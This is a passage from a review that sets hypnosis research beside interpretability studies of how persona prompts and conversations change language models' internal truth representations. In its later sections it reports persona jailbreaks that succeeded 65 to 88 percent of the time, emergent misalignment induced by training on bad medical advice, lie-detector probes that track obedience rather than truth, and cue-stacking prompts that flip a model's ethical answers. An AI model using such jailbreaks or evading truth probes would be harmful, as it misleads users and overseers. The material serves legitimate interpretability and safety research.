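For pain, the evidence is similar but more disputed. Dienes and Perner cite experiments in which highly hypnotizable people relieved pain as well without hypnosis as with it, but other researchers have reported that hypnosis works better. For color, the left-region result in the PET study by Kosslyn's team challenges cold control. Like Kirsch and colleagues, Dienes and Perner attribute the result to the weaker wording of the request to visualize. They predict that the left region would respond if the same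 people deliberately tried to produce an equally vivid experience.

### Paralyzed hands

Suggested paralysis provides another test, because the theories differ over what the person is trying to do. Suppose a hypnotist tells a woman that her left hand is paralyzed and asks her to move it. According to cold control theory, she may unknowingly intend to keep the hand still while acting as if she were trying to move it. Dienes and Perner also describe the opposite possibility, "empty heat", in which she thinks she is trying to move the hand but has formed no intention to do so, and it stays still without any effort.

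In 2003 Ward and colleagues compared paralysis that people experienced after a suggestion with paralysis that they simulated on purpose, and found different brain activity in the two. This counts against the idea that people who report paralysis are knowingly faking it. It doesn't show which theory is right, because a person who imagines that she can't move a limb is doing something different from a person who simply keeps it still, whether or not she knows she is imagining it.

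*The brain under self-control* (2009), by Cojan and colleagues, reports an fMRI experiment in which volunteers prepared to move a hand and then either moved it or held back, depending on a signal. They did this in their normal state, with a hypnotic suggestion that the left hand was paralyzed, and while feigning that paralysis. Under the suggestion, the right motor cortex, which controls the left hand, still became active during preparation. Cojan and colleagues concluded that people still intended to move. That is evidence against empty heat, according to which people would have no intention to move and so no reason to prepare.

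Something must then have stopped the movement. When people feign paralysis, areas of the right frontal lobe that normally hold back responses become active. According to *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality*, a review, Cojan's group found no evidence of this extra inhibition during suggested paralysis. Instead, activity in the motor cortex became more closely linked to activity in the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain's inner surface that researchers associate with mental imagery and thinking about oneself. In HospiMedica's *Imaging the Hypnotized Brain Reveals Neural Mechanisms of Suggested Paralysis*, Cojan interprets this to mean that the suggestion creates an internal representation that guides behavior, and does not block movement directly.

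Suggested and feigned paralysis seem to work by different means, but this doesn't necessarily count against cold control, which predicts the same means only when people have the same intention. The volunteers who feigned paralysis probably intended to keep the hand still, while the precuneus result suggests that the hypnotized ones were imagining a hand that couldn't move. The missing comparison is with people asked to imagine the paralysis as vividly as possible.

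Other studies have found signs of frontal inhibition. *Time-course of motor inhibition during hypnotic paralysis*, a later EEG study by Cojan's group, cites imaging studies in which suggested paralysis changed activity in the ACC and the side of the frontal lobes, in areas that overlap with those used for attention and inhibition. If frontal inhibition causes the paralysis, executive control is involved, which fits cold control better than dissociated control. But the studies disagree too much for us to rely on this argument.

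### Movements that seem to come from outside

The opposite kind of suggestion makes people move while feeling that they aren't the ones doing it. In 2003 Blakemore, Oakley and Frith used hypnosis to make healthy people attribute their own arm movements to an outside source. PET scans showed that the parietal cortex, toward the top and back of the brain, and the cerebellum, at its base, were more active during these movements than during the same movements when people knew they were making them.

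A common explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and responds less to them, which is also why it is hard to tickle yourself. If the suggestion interferes with this prediction, the person's own movement will feel more like one caused by somebody else. If this is right, people who report that the arm moved by itself are describing what they felt. The result fits cold control's idea that an action can stay the same while the feeling of causing it changes. But for Dienes and Perner the error is in a thought about intending, whereas in this explanation it is in how the brain handles sensation.

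*Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* reports an fMRI experiment that separated the feeling of control from awareness of moving. After an induction, highly hypnotizable people moved a joystick with the right hand. Depending on the suggestion, the movement was normal and voluntary, involuntary but something they were aware of, or involuntary and something they were less aware of. According to the review *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis*, when people felt that they had lost control, activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, was less closely linked to activity in the primary motor cortex, which carries them out. When they were less aware of moving, parietal activity fell.

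The weaker link between planning and execution is the imaging result that most favors dissociated control, because in the simplest version of cold control only the thought about the intention should change. But the evidence is weak, because the suggestion that something else is moving the hand may lead people to imagine an outside force, which is a different intention from just moving a joystick. To test this, the experimenters would have to ask the same people to imagine that force deliberately and see whether the link also weakens.

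The fall in parietal activity also makes the 2003 result harder to interpret. The review concludes that the parietal cortex has more to do with awareness of a movement than with feeling in control of it. If so, the extra activity that Blakemore and colleagues found may mean that people were paying more attention to an arm that seemed to be moving by itself. De Pascalis, however, describes evidence that supports a link with feeling in control. When hypnotized people were at rest, with no movement to attend to, those who reported more automaticity had more activity in the parietal operculum, part of the parietal lobe.

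### Two reports to check

A hypnotized person reports what she experiences, such as a colored picture, a milder pain or a hand that won't move. She also reports on agency when she says the experience happened by itself. Either report can be right when the other is wrong. Someone who pictures color vividly without realizing she is doing it is wrong only about agency. Someone whose arm rises because she expects it to, without her intending it, may be right about both.

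Most brain studies of suggestion test whether people experience what they report. It is harder to check their reports of whether they produced the experience themselves. If people can produce an effect equally well on purpose, the suggestion wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show that they intended their response to it.

People also rarely report having either complete control or none. In the Stroop experiment, participants rated their control over the words' meaning at an average of 1.5 out of 3 after the suggestion, 2.1 after the request and 2.4 with neither.

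A hypnotized person may report both seeing a color and that the color came by itself. If deliberate imagining activates a color area as much as a suggestion does, this is a reason to doubt the second report but not the first. Whether vivid imagining should be called seeing is still an open question, and it is equally open for people who know that they are imagining.

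## What does a persona prompt change inside a language model?

A persona prompt is text placed before a conversation to tell a language model which character to be. A model told "You are Charles Darwin, and the year is 1882" will answer in Victorian prose and deny knowing about DNA. As with a hypnotized person, the answers alone don't show whether anything else has changed. But researchers can record every number a model computes while producing an answer, so they can check whether the prompt also changes how the model represents the facts.

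### From text to a truth score

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists, called activations, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta used in several of the studies below, has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that govern each update, and a prompt does not change them.

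A persona prompt leaves a language model's weights fixed, so it can make an answer more likely only by changing the model's activations. With fixed weights, the activations depend only on the text so far, and every prompt changes them, even a greeting. Showing that a persona prompt changes them is therefore trivial. An informative experiment would test whether it changes the activations that separate true statements from false ones, or only those that determine what the character will say.

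To find the activations that carry truth, researchers use a linear probe. They give the model hundreds of statements whose truth they know, record the activations at the end of each one, and fit a formula that gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. Like the neurologic pain signature, w·h is a weighted sum, in this case of the model's activations. We can also picture w as a direction, with true statements lying further along it than false ones. Researchers measure how closely two probes agree by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

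A common measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and, like several other papers, found that accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may detect truth, or something that accompanied truth in its training statements, such as sounding plausible.

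### The direction that separates characters from the Assistant

Persona prompts have a large and orderly effect on activations. AI companies train their models to play a default character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far persona prompts move a model away from that character. They used three models and 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation, and asked the same 240 questions under each. They averaged the activations over the answers that a second model had judged to be in character, which gave one list of numbers per role.

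The main difference between roles was similar in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles.

Pushing the activations along this axis changes behavior, so it does more than describe the roles. When the team told Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Some users try to get harmful answers by assigning a model a villainous persona, and such prompts worked between 65 and 88 percent of the time. To counter them, the team set a floor for the position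 on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the floor. If the activations are below the floor, the formula adds back the shortfall; otherwise it changes nothing. Applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

A model can also leave its default character without a persona prompt. In simulated conversations, it drifted along the axis when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed it about its own awareness, but not when they asked for help with code. Its position depended mostly on the latest message, so it can change quickly.

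The assistant axis varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that its cosine similarity with the English axis was 0.73 in languages with plenty of training text and 0.60 in languages with little. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined smaller components of the activations that were nearly inactive when a model answered as the assistant. They were active in role-play and much more active in stories, so a model may play a character partly with the components it uses to write fiction.

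These results concern which persona the model adopts. A model could move far along the axis while its activations still represented "the Sun orbits the Earth" as false.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with characters whose beliefs we know to be out of date. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic ones, such as a Victorian spiritualist. An AI model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds for every character. The most important kinds are both false:

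- era-believed statements, which the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's contemporaries' view that an aether transmits light waves
- era-false statements on similar topics, which the character would have known to be false

These two kinds have the same truth value and differ only in what the character would think of them. If the probe measures truth and the persona changes only the answers, the probe's readings should shift by the same amount for both kinds.

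The researchers gave Llama its characters in several ways. They used a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge, and a series of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300 answers in character. The most extensive method, Open Character Training, starts with a written description of the character's worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

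With only a system prompt, the model answered in character every time it was asked about its name, birthplace, era or occupation. On broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers averaged 59 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 87 after fine-tuning.

The probe came from 800 true and 800 false statements unconnected with the characters. To make scores comparable, the researchers rescaled them:

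rescaled score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The "lift" is how far a set of falsehoods moves toward 1. The researchers also tested how firmly the model held to a claim. They wrote the claim into the model's side of the conversation, then either objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

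| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Lift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row refers to models trained on harmful data instead of on a character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, because models fine-tuned to play characters asserted old falsehoods fluently but gave them up when challenged, and the probe score hardly changed. The models often backed down while still speaking as the character, so they hadn't simply dropped the role.

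The three lifts are not all measured the same way. The +0.124 is the difference between era-believed and era-false statements at Layer 30, whereas the +0.28 is the direct rise for another set of falsehoods at Layer 56. At Layer 56, the first measure was +0.201 after Open Character Training and −0.029 after fine-tuning on a character. Open Character Training therefore still ranks higher, and the gap between the two methods is wider than in the table.

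### What the protection gap shows

For system prompts, the main result is a comparison that Sturgeon and colleagues call the protection gap:

gap = change in era-believed score − change in era-false score

The persona system prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths. At Layer 30, scores fell by 2.38 for statements that are true in any era, 1.88 for era-false statements, and only 0.91 for era-believed statements, which represent the character's beliefs. Those beliefs gained relative to the other statements only because their scores fell less.

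At Layer 56, the gap for system prompts was +0.86 and was positive for all 15 characters. That figure appears to be in the probe's raw units, not on the scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Open Character Training has a gap of +0.56 in the same list, but about +0.04 with the original probe and rescaled units. The same conversion would put the gap for system prompts at about +0.06. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the rescaled gap for system prompts was +0.033 and was positive for only nine of the 15 characters.

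The gap is small, but it is evidence that a persona changes more than the output. The researchers took the score at the end of a statement in the user's message, before the model had answered. If the prompt had affected only the choice of answer, the gap should have been zero. Some of what the character would believe reaches the activations that the probe reads, so it is fair to call the effect shallow, but not absent.

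Some of the gap may have little to do with the character. When questions and answers replaced the system prompt, the gap on Llama was +0.88 if they covered the right character's life, +0.67 if they gave facts from other characters' lives, and about +0.35 if they gave neutral encyclopedia facts. Mentioning any historical people seems to favor old beliefs somewhat. On Qwen, only the right character's life produced a positive gap.

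A model that takes on a character's worldview should also adopt the character's disbeliefs. A physician from before the 1850s would have rejected germ theory, so in a model that had adopted his worldview, germ theory should score lower than truths he accepted. System prompts and ordinary fine-tuning had no such effect. In Llama, Open Character Training lowered the score by 0.146 on the rescaled measure, and the rate at which the model denied modern truths rose by 37.5 percentage points. However, the drop in score appeared only with a probe refitted to the retrained model, not with the original probe.

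Another weakness is that the probe was unreliable at some layers. The researchers fitted it on plain statements and applied it to text formatted as a chat. In chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones at Layer 56 (AUROC 0.92), but it did no better than chance at Layers 24 to 30. The results at Layer 30, which include the comparisons with other characters' lives, therefore deserve less weight than those at Layer 56.

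### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior to behave badly in general. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice. Llama then gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of unrelated open-ended questions.

They then scored falsehoods of 13 kinds. Scores rose by 0.29 for statements that deny historical atrocities and by 0.27 for statements that praise their perpetrators, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The medical training had not mentioned these events. The probe can therefore register a large change, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain its small response to characters.

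The training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the probe directions before and after training was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for fine-tuning on a character. To check that the lift was not an artifact of refitting the probe, the researchers applied the original probe to the misaligned model, and the lift was larger.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including errors about capital cities, so their high defense rates may reflect a general refusal to back down. The lift also varies with the training. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data, it was +0.18 after 4,000 examples and +0.44 after 7,049. A model trained to be Ada Lovelace reached +0.17 after 7,049 examples.

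*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found emergent misalignment to be fragile. A few good examples seemed to remove it at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data, and the paper describes the evidence for a stable internal signature as limited. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained to assert false facts became more misaligned the more strongly their activations still favored the true fact. Misalignment therefore accompanied a truth representation that had survived, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found one that had moved. The two findings may both be right, since the kinds of training differ and the newer result is a correlation.

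### Conversations that reverse the score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, and with yes-or-no questions. For each question they supplied both answers in turn and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure, the margin, adds up the following difference over all the questions:

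margin = Σ [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

For example, the right answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" is "No". If the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1, the question adds 3 to the margin; with the scores swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe now rates wrong answers as the factual ones.

A simple probe failed when the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the probe's margin went negative even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned to detect something like the answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore fitted a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to find a feature that stayed the same when the expected answer changed.

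They then replayed two conversations. In one, the model comes to claim that it is conscious, and in the other it explains the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

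Gemma had not written either conversation, but a live conversation about consciousness, in which it wrote its own replies, gave similar results. Stories had a much weaker effect. The margin barely changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, presented as the model's own writing, and changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious.

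The most revealing test was a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play, not changes in what the model knows. This is reasonable, since knowledge shouldn't change with every turn of an argument. It also means that a probe score can depend on which speaker the model is playing, even when researchers have tried carefully to prevent this.

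The study covers only a few conversations. Because the researchers measured the score after the answer, they can't show that the representation caused the answer. The chakra result is the stronger of the two, because questions such as whether the model has conscious experience have no agreed answer.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both teams describe their results as role-play, but the truth score barely changed in one study and reversed in the other. The two studies' designs differ in five ways.

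| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the test | A description of a character | Several turns in which the model had already made claims |
| Test items | Beliefs from the character's era | Questions on the topic of the conversation |
| Where they read the score | End of a statement in the user's message | "Yes" or "No" in the model's answer |
| Statements behind the probe | Plain true and false sentences | Questions with answers, some from opposite day |
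| Measure | One set of falsehoods against another | Right answers against wrong answers |

Where the score was read probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's own turn, and their results did not change significantly. The opposite-day questions don't explain it either, because Lampinen and colleagues got similar reversals with a probe fitted without them.

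The text before the test and the choice of test items are more promising explanations, and they are related. In the chakra conversation, the model had already argued for the claims that the researchers then tested, and the margin remained on subjects it had not discussed. The Darwin prompt describes a man without mentioning the aether, and the 32 questions and answers about a character's life don't defend the beliefs in the test. The persona prompt may therefore be closer to the general questions in the conversation study, where little changed. To test this, researchers could have the model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns and then score statements about it.

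*Not One Belief* (2026) supports this explanation. It fitted a truth probe on a model's first answers, then applied the probe without refitting after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept.

### Truth, plausibility or obedience

All of this depends on what the probes measure. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a model would represent truth. A text that contains one false statement is likely to contain another, so a model that works out early whether a source is reliable can better predict what comes next. The paper tested this idea in an artificial setting made up of subjects and attributes. If real models learn truth this way, their representation of it may partly reflect how reliable the current speaker is, and we should expect it to change when the speaker changes. The paper also warns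 that in ordinary text, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit their data, because before any persona prompt, the probe scored the old misconceptions about the same as falsehoods the character would have recognized as false, though the misconceptions presumably sound more plausible. But context can also make a statement more plausible. A belief about the aether is more likely to appear after a description of Darwin than after no description, and the protection gap could reflect that difference.

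*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test. The researchers gave three models 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers. They used falsehoods that the models had produced themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues wrote the false statements into the user's message.

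They tested eight earlier probes and a new one. If true answers always come from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a persona, a probe can succeed just by detecting the persona prompt, so they also placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. In a further test, the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, so a probe that detected rule-following instead of truth would pick the wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC of some probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

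| Statements behind the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false sentences | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same sentences in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe, with instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the older probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was obeying its instructions. The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that obeying conflicted with telling the truth. It separated true answers from the persona's false ones almost perfectly, and its AUROC never fell below 0.90 on the two other models. A model playing a flat-earther evidently still contains information about which answer the ordinary assistant would give.

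This supports the view of Sturgeon and colleagues that a persona prompt leaves most of the truth representation in place. It also raises a problem for their method, because the probe in the first row resembles theirs and did poorly. Their probe had passed a check on chat text at Layer 56, but that check involved no personas.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a probe's reversed score is weak evidence that the truth has disappeared from a model's activations. In the paper's game, a model is given a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the other number. With an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies can't distinguish them. On a model that lied to every rival, such a probe scored 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same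 activations. But the prompt states the number, so the second probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than the model's view of the truth.

This could also have happened in the conversation study. Opposite day separates the truth from the expected answer only by an explicit instruction. A probe fitted on those examples could still track what a believer in chakras would say, because nothing in them distinguished that from the truth.

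Jayabahu also warns that refitting a probe can change the result. With one set of instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a probe refitted to those instructions scored 0.080 on rivals and an unchanged one scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Sturgeon and colleagues faced the same choice when they measured the gap between era-believed and era-false statements on Llama after Open Character Training. The gap was +0.201 with a refitted probe, +0.04 with the original, and +0.39 when they kept the original direction but recalculated the two ends of the scale. All three are positive, but they differ by up to a factor of ten, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

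Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single questions, and they note that models often slip into such characters over long conversations. Applying their probe to the chakra conversation would show whether the model no longer represented the ordinary answer there, or whether the earlier probe had tracked the character's answer instead.

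## Does a persona prompt change a model in the sense in which suggestion changes a brain?

Hypnotic suggestions and persona prompts both use words to make a listener or a model respond as if something were true. Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, argue that hypnotized people and language models also share three deeper features: they respond automatically, they monitor themselves poorly, and the immediate context overrides what they know. The paper is a review with no new measurements, so its case depends on whether earlier studies measured these features in both people and models.

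### Three claimed likenesses

The evidence that hypnotized people respond automatically comes mostly from the Stroop task. Riva and colleagues say that hypnosis increases interference, citing a 1992 study by Dixon and Laurence and a scanning study by Egner and colleagues. But hypnosis did not change reaction times in Egner's study, and the suggestion that words are gibberish reduces interference. Riva and colleagues also cite cold control theory in support, although that theory holds that hypnotized people use ordinary executive control without noticing it.

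The evidence offered for automatic processing in models is their architecture. A model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, with no separate system to check the result. This is equally true of a model with no persona prompt. Hypnosis is supposed to change how a person normally works, but a model always works automatically, so automatic processing can't explain what a persona prompt changes.

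The claim about monitoring has similar problems. Riva and colleagues cite lower ACC activity under hypnosis, but in Egner's study conflict-related ACC activity rose in highly hypnotizable people. Riva's team acknowledges such increases and explains them by proposing that the brain detects conflict but can't correct it. They first write that models lack any supervisory system, but later accept that models can monitor themselves to some extent, though unreliably. They describe no experiment that measured monitoring in the same way in people and models.

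The claim about context has the best support, because researchers have shown many times that suggestions change people's responses and prompts change models' answers. But that alone is a weak similarity, since anything that responds to language depends on context. The review gives a more interesting example in age regression, where a hypnotist suggests that an adult is a child again. People may write in childlike handwriting and report childhood memories, yet keep their adult abilities on tasks the suggestion doesn't mention. Similarly, a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about the ordinary answer.

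Riva and colleagues also write that small models are more "suggestible" than large ones with extensive safety training. In their conversation study, Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for internal changes. The truth scores changed most in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, somewhat less in the 12-billion version and little in the 4-billion version. Both claims could be true if small models changed their answers more easily than their activations, but nobody has shown this.

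Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, use "hypnosis" to mean combining many weak and seemingly irrelevant cues in one prompt until a model gives the answer they want. For example, Qwen3-8B usually answered "no" to an ethical question but almost always answered "yes" after they changed the cues. A hypnotic suggestion, by contrast, openly states what the person should experience.

### The same tests for people and models

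A better comparison takes the tests that researchers use on suggestion and asks how models do on each.

| Test | Suggestion in people | Persona or conversation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change specific to the suggested content? | In one woman, the early response was stronger only for the named shape | Truth scores reversed for chakras but not for general science |
| Does it resemble the response to a real stimulus? | Partly for color, not for faces | Old beliefs stay well below truths |
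| Does it differ from pretence? | Yes for paralysis, mostly no for deafness | Depends on the probe |
| How early does it begin? | About 0.1 seconds in one woman, often after 0.3 | About a third of the way through the layers |
| Does performance improve in a way that is hard to fake? | Yes in the Stroop task, no in the search for shapes | No good evidence yet |
| Does interfering with the process change the response? | A few studies, with mixed results | Often, but the results can be hard to interpret |

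Models do fairly well on the first test. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models to play historical figures and then challenged them. The models defended true statements from the character's era 65 percent of the time, false beliefs from that era 14 percent of the time, and other falsehoods on the same topics only 0.5 percent of the time. But a change can also spread beyond the topic. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on basic questions about itself fell from 90 to 63 percent.

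The comparison with a real stimulus is harder for beliefs. Researchers can't show a model a real aether, so the nearest equivalent of a truly colored picture is a statement the model already treats as true. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the old beliefs averaged 0.43 in the fine-tuned Llama, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era. Training had raised that 0.43 average by only 0.05, so most of it was there before the model took on the character.

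The opposite-day experiment comes closest to a pretence condition. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on general facts from 99 to 12 percent and reversed the simple truth probe's scores. Pretending not to hear similarly shrank the P3b in the deafness experiment.

Opposite day serves a different purpose from a pretence condition in hypnosis research. Franz and colleagues compared pretending with suggestion, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day to fit a better probe. That probe still reversed after the chakra conversation, so the conversation had an effect that opposite day did not. The effect could still have been another kind of pretence, since playing a believer is different from answering backwards.

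Sturgeon and colleagues have separate evidence that their truth probe doesn't just detect what a character would say. They trained another probe to tell beliefs the character would hold from falsehoods the character would reject, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). This makes it less likely that the small gain for the character's beliefs reflects only what the character would endorse. An experiment closer to the hypnosis studies would be to give a model the same character in two wordings, "You are Darwin" and "Pretend to be Darwin", and compare the activations.

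The timing test is less informative for a model, because a model's layers are steps in a calculation that has already taken in the whole conversation, much as a hypnotized person has heard the suggestion before the picture appears. In Gemma, the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could read truth at all, and lasted through the later ones. Lampinen and colleagues took their scores after the answer and Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs before it, so Sturgeon's smaller effect is better evidence on this test than Lampinen's larger reversal.

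The strongest human evidence comes from performance, because highly hypnotizable people got faster on clashing words. Models have something like Stroop interference, so they could in principle show a similar improvement. In a text version of the Stroop task, *CogBattery* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell from 93 percent on matching trials to 56 percent on clashing ones, while people's fell from 98 to 93 percent. On clashing trials, models answered with the written word 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. The gap was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

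Telling a model to ignore a written word may not help it name the color of the ink. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of color words in ink of a different color. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink correctly 60 percent of the time after a short question about the ink color, but 31 percent after a longer instruction to ignore the written word. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it. They may be right, but the two prompts also differed in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent across nine other wordings.

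It is much easier to intervene in a model than in a brain. Researchers studying hypnosis have used magnetic pulses, alcohol, naloxone and eye drops, each of which affects far more than the process in question. Researchers studying a model can change chosen activations and rerun the same text. They can also start every condition from exactly the same state, so the model can't get tired or hold back in the first condition to make the second look better. But Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations in the same direction could have opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation, so showing that an intervention changes behavior doesn't establish what the direction means.

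### A model's text is both the performance and the report

The main difference between the two cases is that a hypnotized person has a perception and also reports it. When a model playing Darwin writes that light travels through an aether, the sentence is both part of the performance and the only report we get. Asking the model what it "really" thinks produces more text from whichever character it is playing at the time.

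Researchers therefore have to choose something inside the model to stand for its unreported processing, which could be a truth score, the answer the default assistant would give, or how the model later reasons from a claim. The choice matters a great deal, since the probes in the persona and conversation studies gave results ranging from almost no change to a full reversal. Hypnosis researchers also have to choose a brain measure, but they can check it against people who see real color or feel real heat.

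A related problem is that a persona prompt is hard to separate from the stimulus. In the color experiments, people heard the suggestion and saw the picture, so researchers could change one and keep the other. A persona prompt and a test question are parts of the same text, and every layer mixes them. Models that take pictures are closer to the human case, but some keep the two inputs too separate. CLIP, one of the systems that Teker and colleagues tested, processes the picture and the text separately and then compares the results. An instruction therefore can't change how CLIP processes the picture, only how the comparison turns out.

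### A proposed experiment: tell a model that a word is gibberish

The word blindness suggestion translates well to models because researchers can test both whether a word's meaning is still readable from the activations and whether it still affects the answer. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment proposed below, though several groups have come close.

The closest is Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, which tests whether a word keeps its old meaning after a prompt redefines it. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. The right answer is now "forest", while the old meaning favors "hospital". A control prompt gives the new definition to a neutral word such as "class". Wang measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer:

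S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = S(neutral word) − S(familiar word)

In one small Gemma model, S averaged 16.6 with neutral words and was 8.0 with "doctor". The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so an accuracy test would have missed the interference. This example was unusually large, but average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7. Interference was larger for words with stronger familiar associations, except when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite.

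Wang then looked for the responsible activations in five small models, using only redefinitions such as "small means big". He copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question about it. This restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost preference. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different example, the recovery fell in all 142 cases. Two of the three places hold the words that differ between the prompts, so copying activations there in an early layer is close to swapping the words back. The result still shows that the interference depends on processing that a researcher can locate and change, which no Stroop study of hypnosis has done.

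Wang's experiment creates a conflict by giving a word a new meaning. Unlike the word blindness studies, it doesn't test whether an instruction can reduce a conflict that was already there.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 word pairs. In sentences where the old word would normally fit, the average probability of the substitute rose from 0 to 59 percent. But a single later sentence that used the word normally could reverse this effect, even though that sentence had little effect by itself. An experiment on gibberish would therefore have to control the text between the instruction and the test.

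Banning a word is different from making it meaningless, but experiments with bans show how much of a concept can remain in a model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention a concept such as a white bear. A probe could still detect the concept, less clearly than when the prompt told them to include it but far better than when the prompt left it out. This is partly because the ban names the concept, but the result was similar when the prompt only described it. The models' text was also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that banned words became more likely again after the ban, especially when long or related text followed it.

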